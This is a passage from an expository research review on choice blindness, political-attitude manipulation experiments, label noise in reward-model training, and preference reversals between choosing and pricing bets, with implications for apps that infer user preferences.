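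Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. Of the 50 people, 39 missed all four of theirs. Wu had several language models compare each justification with both answers, and then checked the results by hand:

| What the justification contained | Justifications |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the selected answer | 18 (9%) |
| Details from the answer the person had really selected | 69 (34.5%) |
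| Details from the swapped answer | 42 (21%) |
| Only general praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 (35.5%) |

So the clear cases of people adopting the swapped answer are 21% of the total, far below 91%. In one, the participant had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the swapped answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. The 69 pairings of person and answer in the second row look more like the pension results. Someone who expects to see their own choice can justify it from memory without reading the page closely.

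The 91% is also not an estimate of how many training labels are wrong, because each participant's first click still recorded their choice. The swap would corrupt the data only if something replaced that click, for instance if a company stored the answer people justified afterward. Wu acknowledges that ordinary annotation doesn't require justifications and often keeps both answers on screen.

Wu ran a separate experiment, without participants, to see how much wrong labels would damage reward models, which learn from annotators' comparisons to score answers. These models use the same formula that turned Ruth's weights into a 60% chance, with the difference between two answers' scores in place of w·Δx. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons from a public dataset, reversed some of the labels at random and trained reward models on the altered data. Wu measured the strength of each model's signal as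 the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers, using comparisons with their original labels.

Reversing about 16% of the labels halved this gap for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion, it took about 33%. Accuracy, meaning how often the model scored the preferred answer higher, changed little. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

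If 90 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the log-odds of A are about 2.2. If 20% of the labels on each side then flip, A keeps 72 votes and gains 2 from B, for a total of 74. The log-odds fall to about 1.05, less than half their original value, but accuracy doesn't change because it depends only on which answer wins, and A still does.

A narrower gap would do little harm if the ranking of answers stayed the same. To test whether it did, Wu had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers to each prompt, and a model trained on the original labels judged the picks. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of wrong labels grew and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

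Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the 30% of comparisons that were closest nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30% that were clearest left it largely intact. If people are most likely to overlook errors when they barely prefer one option, a confirmation step would miss the most damaging errors.

### Did people really fail to notice?

Someone who says nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. Grassi and colleagues tested this with a computer version of the task that included eight swaps per person. They measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterward, they revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30 pairs.

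In one experiment, 41 people chose between color photographs. They objected to 56% of the swaps and later identified 83% of the rest. In another, 23 people chose between faces and later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not objected to. In both experiments, people's pupils widened even at swaps they didn't mention.

People had ordinary reasons for keeping quiet. Of the ten participants in the photograph experiment who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Other participants thought they had pressed the wrong key. Eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for choosing the picture on the screen, so a fluent explanation doesn't prove that the speaker believes they made the choice. Some may have changed their minds. One participant, who later identified the swap, had remarked that the two pictures were similar but the one on the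 screen looked more vivid, which is closer to endorsing a choice than to recognizing it.

Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about 65% of the swaps they didn't report. Most of these were swaps of color photographs, which are much easier to remember than strangers' faces. The estimate for faces alone, 29%, may be too low, since people could later pick out only 53% of the face swaps they had objected to aloud. But they took the memory test after learning about the trick, so they may have worked out some answers in hindsight. Eight swaps, each with five seconds to look before speaking, are also easier to catch than three quick card tricks.

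The Lund researchers had considered and rejected covert awareness. In the preference-change paper, Johansson and colleagues cited their group's unpublished eye-tracking data, in which pupils did not widen at unnoticed swaps. But Grassi and colleagues describe a 2023 paper by the same five researchers in which pupils did widen at such swaps. The five attributed the widening to mental effort without awareness.

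Politeness could also keep people quiet, especially with an experimenter across the table. Hall and colleagues replied that it takes no courage to say that a second spoonful of jam tastes different. They also asked shoppers about the swap after revealing it, when shoppers would be tempted to claim they had noticed. But one of their results fits the politeness explanation. Shoppers who expected to take their chosen tea home as a gift reported 20% of the swaps, while the others reported 46%. Hall and colleagues thought it more likely that the shoppers without a gift had overclaimed, and they found no such difference for jam. Wu's annotators worked online and still missed 91%, so embarrassment in front of another person can't be the whole explanation. The annotators could still have assumed that the website had made a mistake.

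People may have had no real preference to begin with. The shoppers found the products easy to tell apart, but someone can tell two jams apart without caring which they get. In the face experiment, people repeated 93% of their unswapped choices, which is better evidence of a stable preference, although explaining a choice may itself have strengthened it. Wu's annotators seem to have had weaker preferences, since their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and chance agreement would be 50%.

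Forgetting could plausibly explain why people accept a swapped face, but it is a less plausible reason for accepting a swapped pension fund. McLaughlin and Somerville gave participants a short memory quiz, which they call imperfect, and the scores did not significantly predict who noticed a swap. The participants who described the original fund when explaining their choice are stronger evidence, because they plainly remembered what they had been looking for.

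### Being told and being asked

In these experiments, the experimenter didn't ask people at the moment of the swap whether the choice was theirs, but assumed it was and asked for reasons. In the 2005 paper, Johansson and colleagues wrote that they had "no doubt" most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to detect them. The low detection rates therefore apply better to an app that displays "You prefer cheap flats, so here are some more" than to one that displays "Is this right?" and gets a considered answer. A user who taps yes to reach the listings is probably somewhere in between.

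People can also be mistaken when they reject a choice. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected the face they wanted when they had reached it through a wrong movement. Rejecting it also changed their later preferences.

The swaps also falsified what people had chosen, not weights that a model had inferred from their choices. A shopper who accepts the wrong jam may still know how much sweetness matters to them, so the swap doesn't show whether they would accept a false statement about how much it matters. People might catch such a statement more easily than a swap, since they have opinions about their own tastes. But it might also be harder to catch, because Ruth can remember picking a particular flat but not a rate of $50 for ten minutes that a system calculated from 200 choices.

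## Accepting an altered summary of one's moral and political views

In 2006, James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that the experiments with swapped faces concerned choices nobody cares much about, and suggested that moral issues would be a more convincing test. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) describes how the Lund group responded by altering people's answers to surveys about their moral and political views. In several studies, the researchers also added up the altered answers and asked people to explain the total. Showing someone such a total comes close to showing them a false inferred profile, although a tally of 12 answers is much simpler than a set of fitted weights.

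### A survey with reversed statements

For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) recruited 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated statements of broad moral principles, and the rest rated statements about issues in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight terrorism.

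The survey was on a clipboard, and a lightly glued slip of paper covered some of the statements on the first page. When people folded that page over the back of the board, the slip stuck to the board. When they turned back to the first page, their marks were beside statements that meant the opposite. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted to.

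People read aloud three statements, two of which had been reversed. Before they explained each answer, the experimenter put it into words ("so you do agree that...") so that nobody would misunderstand what the rating implied.

People corrected 41% of the reversals on the spot. If reversals that people claimed only afterward to have found odd also count as noticed, the total is 47%, though the published figures don't quite add up and it may be nearer 46%. Including these later claims also narrows the gap between the two surveys. People corrected 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues on the spot, but the totals were 44% and 50%.

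The result looks worse when we count people instead of statements (69% accepted at least one reversal), because most people had two chances to miss one. If they had a 50% chance of catching each reversal, 75% would have missed at least one.

Explanations here mostly supported the reversed answer, whereas in the pension experiment most explanations after an unnoticed swap described the fund people had really picked. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing the original answers, and they unanimously judged that 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The experimenter's restatement may have contributed to this, because people could learn from it which conclusion to defend.

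### A false score during an election campaign

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) surveyed 160 people before Sweden's 2010 election. Participants marked their voting intention on a 100-millimeter line that ran from certain support for the left-wing coalition to certain support for the right-wing one. They then rated 12 issues that divided the coalitions, such as gasoline taxes and unemployment benefits.

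The experimenter watched 113 of these people answer, secretly filled in a matching sheet that favored the other coalition, and stuck it over their answers. The sheet changed 6.8 answers per person on average. People had to explain about four of the changed answers, and they corrected 22% of those. 47% of people corrected none.

Next, the experimenter laid a transparent red and blue template over the sheet, and he and the participant counted the answers on each side. For 92% of participants, the score favored the coalition opposed to their original position, and all of them accepted it as their own. The experimenters failed to produce a false score for the other 8%, presumably because these participants had corrected too many answers.

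Hall and colleagues point out that the score followed logically from answers people had already let stand, and that people had watched it being counted. So the 92% doesn't show how well people judge a summary by itself. Ruth had no earlier answers or count to check her $50 against.

Finally, people marked their voting intention again. On average, it had moved 15.9 millimeters toward the false score. In a control group of 47 people who saw their true score, it moved 1.7 millimeters toward that score. Hall and colleagues concluded that 48% of the people with altered answers were willing to consider changing sides. That figure combines several groups:

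| Voting intention before and after the false score | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Switched from one coalition to the other | 10% |
| Went from a coalition to undecided | 19% |
| Went from undecided to a coalition | 6% |
| Undecided both times | 12% |

The last group was open to either side before the experiment, so the false score can account for at most 35%. Another 10% moved at least 20 millimeters toward the false score without changing category.

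Many more people therefore accepted the score than voted by it. About half of those who did not change their vote cited their ideological identity or how they had voted before. They could accept the score as a correct count of their answers without letting it guide their vote. At least one person was relieved to hear about the trick: "pheeew… I'm not a social democrat after all!"

### The same experiment in Argentina

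Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the study with 56 people in Buenos Aires before Argentina's 2015 presidential runoff, using the same kind of paper trick. Participants failed to notice 60% of the altered answers they had to explain, but nobody who had favored a candidate switched. At the 10% rate seen in Sweden, about five would have. Some said they felt too strongly to vote for the other party, and others said the questions had left out what they cared about.

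A web version, which 3,106 people completed, came closer to a confirmation step. The website showed each person four of their 12 answers and asked whether they wanted to change each one. For most participants, it had changed two of the four to a mild version of the opposite view. The explicit question helped people separate altered answers from unaltered ones, but they still kept 55% of the altered answers, compared with about 93% of the unaltered ones.

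People also rated their confidence in each answer they saw. Of the 816 people who kept both altered answers, 60% were less confident in both of those than in either of the unaltered ones. If the alterations had made no difference, this would have been true of about one person in six.

Part of the gap arose because the altered answers were always mild, and people tend to be less confident in mild views. But confidence still averaged 74 out of 100 for the altered answers, compared with 80 for true answers that were about equally mild. A confidence rating could therefore reveal doubts that a yes/no answer would not.

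At the end, the website claimed that a complex algorithm had placed people closer to the candidate they opposed, using phrases such as "machine learning" to sound scientific. Only 5% of the people with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those whose answers were unaltered. Rieznik and colleagues take this to mean that people did not endorse the score. But someone could believe that their opinions were closer to one candidate's and still vote for the other, perhaps because they trusted that candidate more.

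### Telling Americans they were open-minded

The Swedish score put people in the opposing camp, but Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, made people's views look more moderate. Six weeks before the 2016 US presidential election, they asked people in and around New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as experience and courage. For each trait, people marked a line with one candidate at either end, placing the mark closer to the candidate they thought had more of it.

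The experimenters pasted over the answers of 69 of the 122 people in the final sample, moving an average of 8.5 of the 12 marks toward the middle. People corrected only 12% of the altered answers they discussed. The experimenters then counted how many marks favored Clinton, favored Trump, or fell in the middle 30% of the line, a zone they called "open-minded". That zone now held the most marks for nearly everyone with altered answers. The experimenters told people this and asked if they knew why.

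Two raters judged that 94% of these people justified the false score. In the control group, whose answers were unaltered, 90% justified their true score. The explanations therefore did not show whether a summary was false.

This doesn't prove that people can't tell a true profile from a false one, because the question assumed the score was right and asked only for a reason. "Open-minded" is also a flattering description that many people would apply to themselves whatever their answers. A mark in the middle of the line for courage means the two candidates seem equally brave, which a closed-minded party loyalist could also believe. Strandberg and colleagues acknowledge that calling people "wishy-washy" might have produced different results.

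They repeated the experiment online with 498 people a few days before the election. This time, they told people to look over their answers and change any they wanted to, and people corrected 41% of the alterations. Afterward, just over 70% of both Clinton and Trump supporters in the altered group justified their supposed open-mindedness.

The false summary did not change people's overall judgment of the candidates in either experiment. In New York, people with altered answers rated the two candidates' competence 53 points apart on average, compared with 48 points in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, and a moderating effect would have narrowed the gap. People who had just explained why they took a middle position still preferred the same candidate.

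### Views a week later

To see whether a false answer has lasting effects, researchers have to delay telling people about the trick. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week. They ran the same experiment twice, with 140 and then 232 people, mostly recruited on campus.

Each person used a tablet to rate 12 political proposals from 0 to 100. The software then moved two of the answers to the other side of the scale, and the experimenter went through four answers with the person, including those two. Half the people only read each answer aloud and stated whether they agreed with the proposal. The others also had to explain why. Anyone could press a button to change an answer. People rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week.

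They corrected 48% of the alterations in the first experiment and 50% in the second. When they accepted an alteration, their later ratings moved toward it. These are the average shifts, estimated from both experiments together:

| What people did with the altered answer they accepted | Shift minutes later | Shift a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Only read it aloud | 20 points | 10 points |
| Also explained it | 30 points | 20 points |

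After a week, 41% of the altered answers that participants had accepted in the first experiment, and 47% in the second, were still on the false side of the scale. Only 12% and 17% of the unaltered answers had changed sides.

As with the swapped faces, people may have missed the alterations mainly where their views were weak and easy to shift anyway. Counting every altered answer, corrected or not, avoids this problem and shows that the false answers moved ratings by about 12 or 13 points within minutes and by about 5 and 7 points after a week. The effect lasted, but it was smaller than it appears from the table.

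The effect of explaining is also uncertain. People who had to explain their answers corrected about ten percentage points more of the alterations, although the difference was not statistically significant. The alterations they still accepted may have concerned especially weak views, which could account for some of their larger shift. Across all altered answers, the extra effect of explaining was about 3 points and was not statistically significant in either experiment. When people accepted an alteration, the length of their explanation had no clear relationship with the size of the shift, but among those who corrected one, people who had first spent longer on the false answer shifted further toward it. The researchers had the impression that these people often began to argue for the false answer before backtracking.

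Asking "Why?" as a follow-up question in a confirmation step is therefore risky. It may prompt some people to notice an error, but it may lead people who miss it to convince themselves that a false profile is accurate.

### Who corrects an altered answer

A system could rely more on users' answers if it knew who was likely to catch errors. Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, looked for such signs among 118 people, who corrected 58.4% of 347 alterations to their political views. The researchers compared three measures of how strongly a person held a view:

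- extremity, the distance of the answer from the middle of the scale
- centrality, how important the issue was to the person
- commitment, how confident the person was of being right

People were clearly more likely to correct an altered answer when their original answer was more extreme. An increase in extremity of one standard deviation, a typical difference between answers, multiplied the odds of a correction by nearly four. People might have noticed these changes more easily because an extreme answer has to move farther to reach the other side of the scale. But how far past the middle the altered answer landed mattered much less, which suggests that the strength of the original view also affected whether people corrected it.

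The same increase in commitment roughly doubled the odds of correction, and the same increase in centrality raised them by about half. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. Strandberg and colleagues concluded that only extremity predicted correction, but warned that their sample was small. In the larger of the two week-long experiments, confidence predicted correction even after controlling for extremity. Average confidence was 77 out of 100 for the answers people later corrected and 58 for those they didn't. So commitment probably matters, but the evidence on centrality is too weak to tell whether it does.

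In the moral survey, people failed to notice 31% of the reversals even when their original answers were at the very ends of the scale.

General descriptions of a person were less useful. People who said they had strong moral opinions or were politically engaged usually did no better than others. Neither interest in politics nor enjoyment of hard thinking clearly predicted correction among the 118 people. Those who scored higher on a short test of trick math problems corrected more, but few apps could ask users to take such a test.

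People often gave wrong reasons for correcting an answer. They said they had misread something in 37% of corrections, complained about the equipment in 34%, and said they had changed their minds in the other 29%. Yet the new answers were, on average, within ten points of the originals. An app that relied on these explanations would sometimes record a change of mind when the user had only restored an old view.

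### What acceptance of a true summary would mean

Someone who accepts a false summary may have had no settled view to compare it with. On this reading, people form an attitude when they need one, from whatever information is available, including the summary they are shown. They would also accept an accurate summary, but reading it would help create the attitude it describes, so their agreement would be poor evidence of what they valued before.

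Unaltered answers were fairly stable, which is a difficulty for this reading. In the first week-long experiment, they moved only about 2 points on average. People could have rebuilt the same attitude from the same memories and beliefs, but then those memories and beliefs would be stable enough for a system to learn from.

In the two Swedish studies, Hall and colleagues favored the idea that people are more open to other positions than their ratings suggest. A voter who marks 90 might also be comfortable with 60. If so, people with extreme answers would find a milder false summary almost as acceptable as their true one, and some would soften the true one when they saw it. Accepting a summary would show only that it was within the range they could accept.

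The New York results fit this prediction, but the flattering label could have produced them too. Openness to moderate positions explains the moral survey less well, since the reversals people accepted moved their answers to the opposite side of a nine-point scale, by an average of 4.4 points. This openness also doesn't explain why people who accepted a moderate summary rated the candidates just as they would have otherwise.

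Another possibility is that people trust the form. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people reason, probably without being aware of it, that they marked the answers themselves, so the answers must show what they think unless they made several large mistakes. If so, people accept a faithful summary because the record looks reliable, not because they have checked it against their values, and they would start rejecting true summaries as well as false ones if they came to distrust the record.

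This would help explain why Americans corrected 12% of the alterations on paper but 41% online, where they could easily imagine a software error. But the online participants had also been told to check their answers, and people in the Swedish park corrected 41% of the reversals on paper. A better test would be to warn some people that the software sometimes garbles answers, and see whether they also "correct" answers that weren't altered.

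People's trust in their own marks would only partly carry over to an inferred profile. Ruth never wrote down $50, so she would have to trust the software instead of her own handwriting.

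## When choosing and pricing imply different preferences

In the experiments with swapped faces and altered surveys, an experimenter created the false profile, but people's unaltered answers can also produce two conflicting profiles. The best-known case is preference reversal, in which someone ranks two options one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them.

### One pair of bets

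The economists David Grether and Charles Plott used this pair in a 1979 experiment:

- the safe bet, with a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1
- the long shot, with an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50

A bet's expected value is what it would pay on average over many plays. For the safe bet, that is 35/36 × $4 − 1/36 × $1, or about $3.86. For the long shot, it is 11/36 × $16 − 25/36 × $1.50, or about $3.85. These values are so close that a person could sensibly prefer either bet.

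In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had already given students the same pair of bets, with 100 points in place of each dollar. One student, whose interview they transcribed, had chosen the safe bet all three times he saw the pair. But when asked for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, he gave a higher price for the long shot (550 points) than for the safe bet (400 points).

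A model like the one fitted to Ruth's flats would give opposite results for his two kinds of answer. The safe bet's chance of winning is 67 percentage points better, and the long shot's prize is $12 bigger. The possible losses are close enough to ignore here. His choice implies that 67 points of chance matter more to him than $12 of prize, which makes ten points worth more than $1.80, while his prices imply that ten points are worth less than that. With more answers, the software could estimate exact values, and the profiles based on his choices and on his prices would each be faithful to the answers behind them.

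### How often people reverse

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 173 students chose between imaginary bets and priced the same bets about an hour later. When they had chosen the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 83% of the time. They priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time after choosing the long shot. The students didn't seem indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the average for choices of the safe bet was 3.1 whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice.

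In another experiment, 14 students played for real money. They chose between the bets in each pair three times and priced each bet three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final round. The selling procedure gave students a reason to name the lowest price they would really accept. After a student named a price, a roulette wheel generated an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise played it. Asking $5.50 for a bet that is worth $4 to you can't raise the offer, but it would make you miss a sale at $5. Eleven of the 14 students still reversed at least once.

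Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran it for ten weeks. Forty-four people finished a game, including seven who worked as dealers themselves. They bought their own chips, and the largest loss was $82.75. When players chose the safe bet, they made the predicted reversal 81% of the time, putting a higher price on the riskier bet.

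The casino game also included bets that lose money on average. In one such pair, a player could either win 7 chips or, with a 7/12 chance, lose 17. In the other bet, the player would probably win 11 chips but had a 2/12 chance of losing 97. When players chose to play the bet with the big possible loss, they later offered more to get rid of it than to get rid of the other bet 76% of the time. This helps rule out two duller explanations of the effect. People might ask high prices for long shots out of a habit of haggling, or because they enjoy gambling and don't want to sell. But with unfavorable bets, both motives would have worked against the reversal. (The 76% leaves out about a third of the unfavorable pairs, mostly because players priced one of the two bets as if it were favorable.)

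Grether and Plott set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and students' expectation that psychologists, who had run the earlier experiments, would deceive them. Then they designed experiments to rule out as many of these as they could. If carelessness was the cause, paying people according to their answers should have reduced reversals, but people reversed more often with payment than without it. Collins and James (2015) note that the effect persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes of method.

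| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, casino, favorable bets | 81% | 10% |
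| Grether and Plott, no payment by results | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott, payment by results | 70% | 13% |

Each percentage is a share of the choices that could have led to that reversal.

### Why the prize counts for more in a price

The main explanation is that people give dollar amounts more weight when their answer is also in dollars. A person pricing the long shot starts from its $16 prize and lowers it to allow for the poor odds. Since a probability doesn't convert easily into money, the adjustment is rough and usually too small. A person pricing the safe bet starts from $4 and needs to make hardly any adjustment. People choosing between the bets have no such starting point, because they can compare the two prizes with each other and the two chances with each other.

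The prices in the first experiment fit this account. On average, students' asking prices were seven cents below expected value for safe bets and $3.56 above it for long shots. Buyers named lower prices than sellers, which probably explains why the experiment with buying prices produced fewer reversals.

That experiment also gives the most direct evidence that people weigh a bet's attributes differently when choosing than when pricing. It had 66 students and 49 pairs of bets. The more the long shot could lose compared with the safe bet, the more students chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82), but this difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The bigger the long shot's prize compared with the safe bet's, the more students priced the long shot higher (0.55), but this difference in prizes was almost unrelated to their choices (−0.03). Someone who fitted a model to the choices would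 conclude that these students care about losses but not prizes, and fitting it to the prices would lead to the opposite conclusion. The chances of winning varied too little across the pairs to show how much weight students gave them.

People also approach the two tasks differently. Schkade and Johnson (1989), in *Cognitive Processes in Preference Reversals*, used a computer to record how people looked up information about bets. People were much faster when choosing than when judging, and they often compared the two options directly. When judging, they tended to consider one option and then the other.

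In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman published a test of what causes these reversals. They added a third option, a sure sum between the person's two prices. For the student who asked $4 for the safe bet and $5.50 for the long shot, it could be $4.75. If he would rather have $4.75 than the long shot, he overpriced the long shot at $5.50. But if he prefers the long shot to $4.75, $4.75 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot, his preferences are circular and no ranking can describe them. Only about a tenth of the reversals were circular, while about two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone. The same researchers also found reversals without gambling, when people chose a smaller, earlier payment but put a higher price on a larger, later one.

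This test compares a price with two choices, so it shows that people's choices agree with each other more than with their prices. That makes the price look like the mistake, but it doesn't show that the choices are what people would want on reflection.

The prices people name can also reflect outside information. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences...* proposes that naming an amount of money makes people think of standards such as the market price of similar goods. If an app asked Ruth what a shorter commute was worth to her, she might answer with the extra rent landlords charge near the center. Her answer could then be steadier than her choices without being better evidence of what she values.

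### Arguing with people about their answers

After the experiment with real money, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students who had reversed. They explained the inconsistency and tried to get each student to change an answer, pressing harder if the student resisted. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three more gave in only when they saw how somebody could use their answers to take money from them, which is a different argument from pointing out that they had broken an abstract rule. The last two refused and insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. Lichtenstein and Slovic don't say whether the other nine changed their choices or their prices.

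The interview with the student who had asked 400 and 550 points is more informative than the counts. He said he would have asked more for the safe bet, but 400 was the most it could pay, so his price couldn't fully reflect how much he liked it. He chose 550 for the long shot because the chance of winning was about a third and 550 is about a third of 1,600, but this ignored the possible loss. With the loss and the exact odds included, the figure would have been 385, which is below his price for the safe bet, and his prices would no longer have conflicted with his choice. The interviewer never pointed this out, so nobody knows whether he would have accepted the correction.

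Instead, she took him through a series of trades. He would buy the long shot from her for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and sell her the safe bet for 401. He would then be back where he started but 149 points poorer, and she could do it again. He laughed and agreed that his answers didn't fit together. He first considered lowering the 550. But when she told him it would have to drop to 399 or less, he said that would be "just to make myself look rational", because he wouldn't really sell the bet for so little. He then considered choosing the long shot instead, but admitted he would be happier playing the safe bet.

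This student recognized both of his answers and still endorsed them after half an hour of argument, although he could see that together they would lose him money. Another student defended using two methods, saying that neither was really accurate but both were good enough for betting. A third justified his price for a long shot by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter replied that his chance of winning was far below a half, he said he hadn't been thinking about the odds. Unlike the other two students' answers, his price sounds like an oversight he might have been glad to correct.

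It is hard to tell how many of the nine who changed were correcting an error and how many just wanted the questioning to stop. The interviewer told the student with the 550 price that she had pushed him as far as she could "short of actually insulting you". An app that keeps asking a user to resolve a conflict could also get a consistent profile because the user is tired of being asked.

### Losing money to one's own answers

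Some later experiments used real trades. In *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) traded against people who had reversed, and the reversals became smaller in dollar terms but not much rarer. A person can lose less without changing either ranking. If the student with the 550 price had lowered it to 450, he would have lost 49 points in each round of trades instead of 149, and he would still have preferred the bet he priced lower.

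Chu and Chu (1990) had more success in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. People in their experiment had to go through the losing trades whenever their choices and prices conflicted, as Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) describe in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. Participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and kept doing so with new pairs of bets.

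*Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) provides the clearest evidence about which answer people give up. After a similar lesson, people stopped reversing mainly by lowering their prices for the long shot rather than changing their choices. The lesson carried over to imaginary gambles for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where nobody could take their money. In a later study by Cherry and Shogren, which Loomes and colleagues also describe, hypothetical examples of the trades reduced reversals too, even though people lost no real money.

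The lower prices fit the finding by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman that people overprice long shots. Together, the two results are fairly good evidence that when a choice and a price conflict, people would rather keep the choice. Convenience could explain some of this, though, because lowering a number on a form is easier than giving up the bet one wants to play. In the later study, people also went on to lower their prices for unlikely prizes outside the reversal tasks, so some may have learned to distrust long shots in general rather than learned anything about their own values.

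### Constructed or discovered

One interpretation is that people often have no price for a bet, or a flat, until somebody asks for one. They then construct a price on the spot, and the question affects the result. If so, neither of the student's answers is a distorted report of a value he already had. Slovic became one of the best-known advocates of this view, but his early work with Lichtenstein was more cautious. In their casino report, they wrote that people's shortcuts can "do an injustice" to an "underlying system of values", which implies that such a system exists.

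In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, Plott (1996) proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but express them badly when a task is new to them. On this view, practice, feedback and having something at stake gradually remove the mistakes.

The two sides disagree, first, about whether stable preferences plus mistakes could produce the reversals at all. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of this idea. Suppose a share p of answers come from a true preference for the safe bet, and people sometimes slip when choosing and sometimes, at a different rate, when pricing. Write a and d for the shares of consistent answers (safe bet both times, long shot both times), and b and c for the shares of the two reversals. Whatever the rates of slips, the model implies that

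p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

In the first experiment, a was 0.085, d was 0.459, b was 0.425 and c was 0.031, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. The other two experiments also gave impossible values, so Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected the idea that slips alone explain the effect.

Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010), in *Preference Reversals*, reanalyzed data from many experiments and found that when the incentives reward people for revealing their true preferences, a model of stable preferences with errors fits as well as any model could. This weakens the argument that reversals prove people have no stable preferences. It doesn't show that prices are a reliable guide to what people want, because a model can fit well by treating many of the prices as errors.

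The other disagreement is about why reversals fade with experience. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people price bets in repeated auctions, and reversals became less frequent and less lopsided. Plott's hypothesis predicts this, but Loomes and colleagues point out that copying the market price could produce it too. In these auctions, whoever asks the least sells at the second-lowest price asked. If five people ask $4, $4.50, $5.50, $6 and $7 for the long shot, the market price is $4.50, a dollar below the median. If people then move their prices toward the market price, most will ask for less next time. Prices for the safe bet have little room to move, so the long shot's price falls further and reversals disappear, even if nobody has learned anything about what they want. In Cox and Grether's data, people's prices did follow the market prices they had seen.

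Pricing mistakes in a market also cost money only some of the time. Suppose the long shot is really worth $4 to someone who asks $5.50. If the market price is $5, they miss a sale they would have wanted and have a reason to lower their price. If it is $3.50, they wouldn't have sold even if they had asked $4, so the mistake costs them nothing.

Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets designed to test whether people were learning or just copying. With experience, the usual gap between what people ask as sellers and offer as buyers shrank, as Plott would expect, but preference reversals did not decline. Loomes and colleagues accept that losing money within minutes of a bad answer makes people more careful, but argue that outside the laboratory, ordinary people encounter trades like Chu and Chu's mostly in confidence tricks. On this evidence, ordinary market experience can't be relied on to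 make someone's prices agree with their choices.

Values may also shift while people are choosing. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024) reanalyzed an experiment in which 30 people said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, up to $3, and then chose between pairs of them. The same snack came up several times, and its apparent value changed over the session. The study's explanation is that people build up a snack's value by searching their memories for reasons to want it. A defender of discovered preferences could accept the data and say that the search uncovered what people had liked all along.

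The dispute matters in practice if Ruth's choices imply that ten minutes are worth $50 to her but she says $30 when asked for a figure. If she has a stable preference that she expresses badly at first, the app should let her practice on more flats and give her later answers more weight. If she instead forms her preference partly in response to how she is asked, more practice may only make her better at answering one kind of question. The app would then do better to ask in the form closest to the decision it will make for her. For a ranked list of flats, that means asking her to choose between flats.

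## Choosing between an accepted rule and the choices that break it

The student who asked 550 points for the long shot had never agreed that his prices and choices should match. His interviewer took that rule for granted and argued for it. Other experimenters have asked people about the rule itself. In the full version of their design, people first accept or reject a general rule of consistent choice, such as transitivity, which tells anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to choose A over C. They then make choices that may break the rule. If that happens, the experimenter shows them the rule and the choices together, and they can change the choices, drop the rule or leave both alone. (Moral philosophers do something similar when they adjust principles and judgments about cases to fit each other.)

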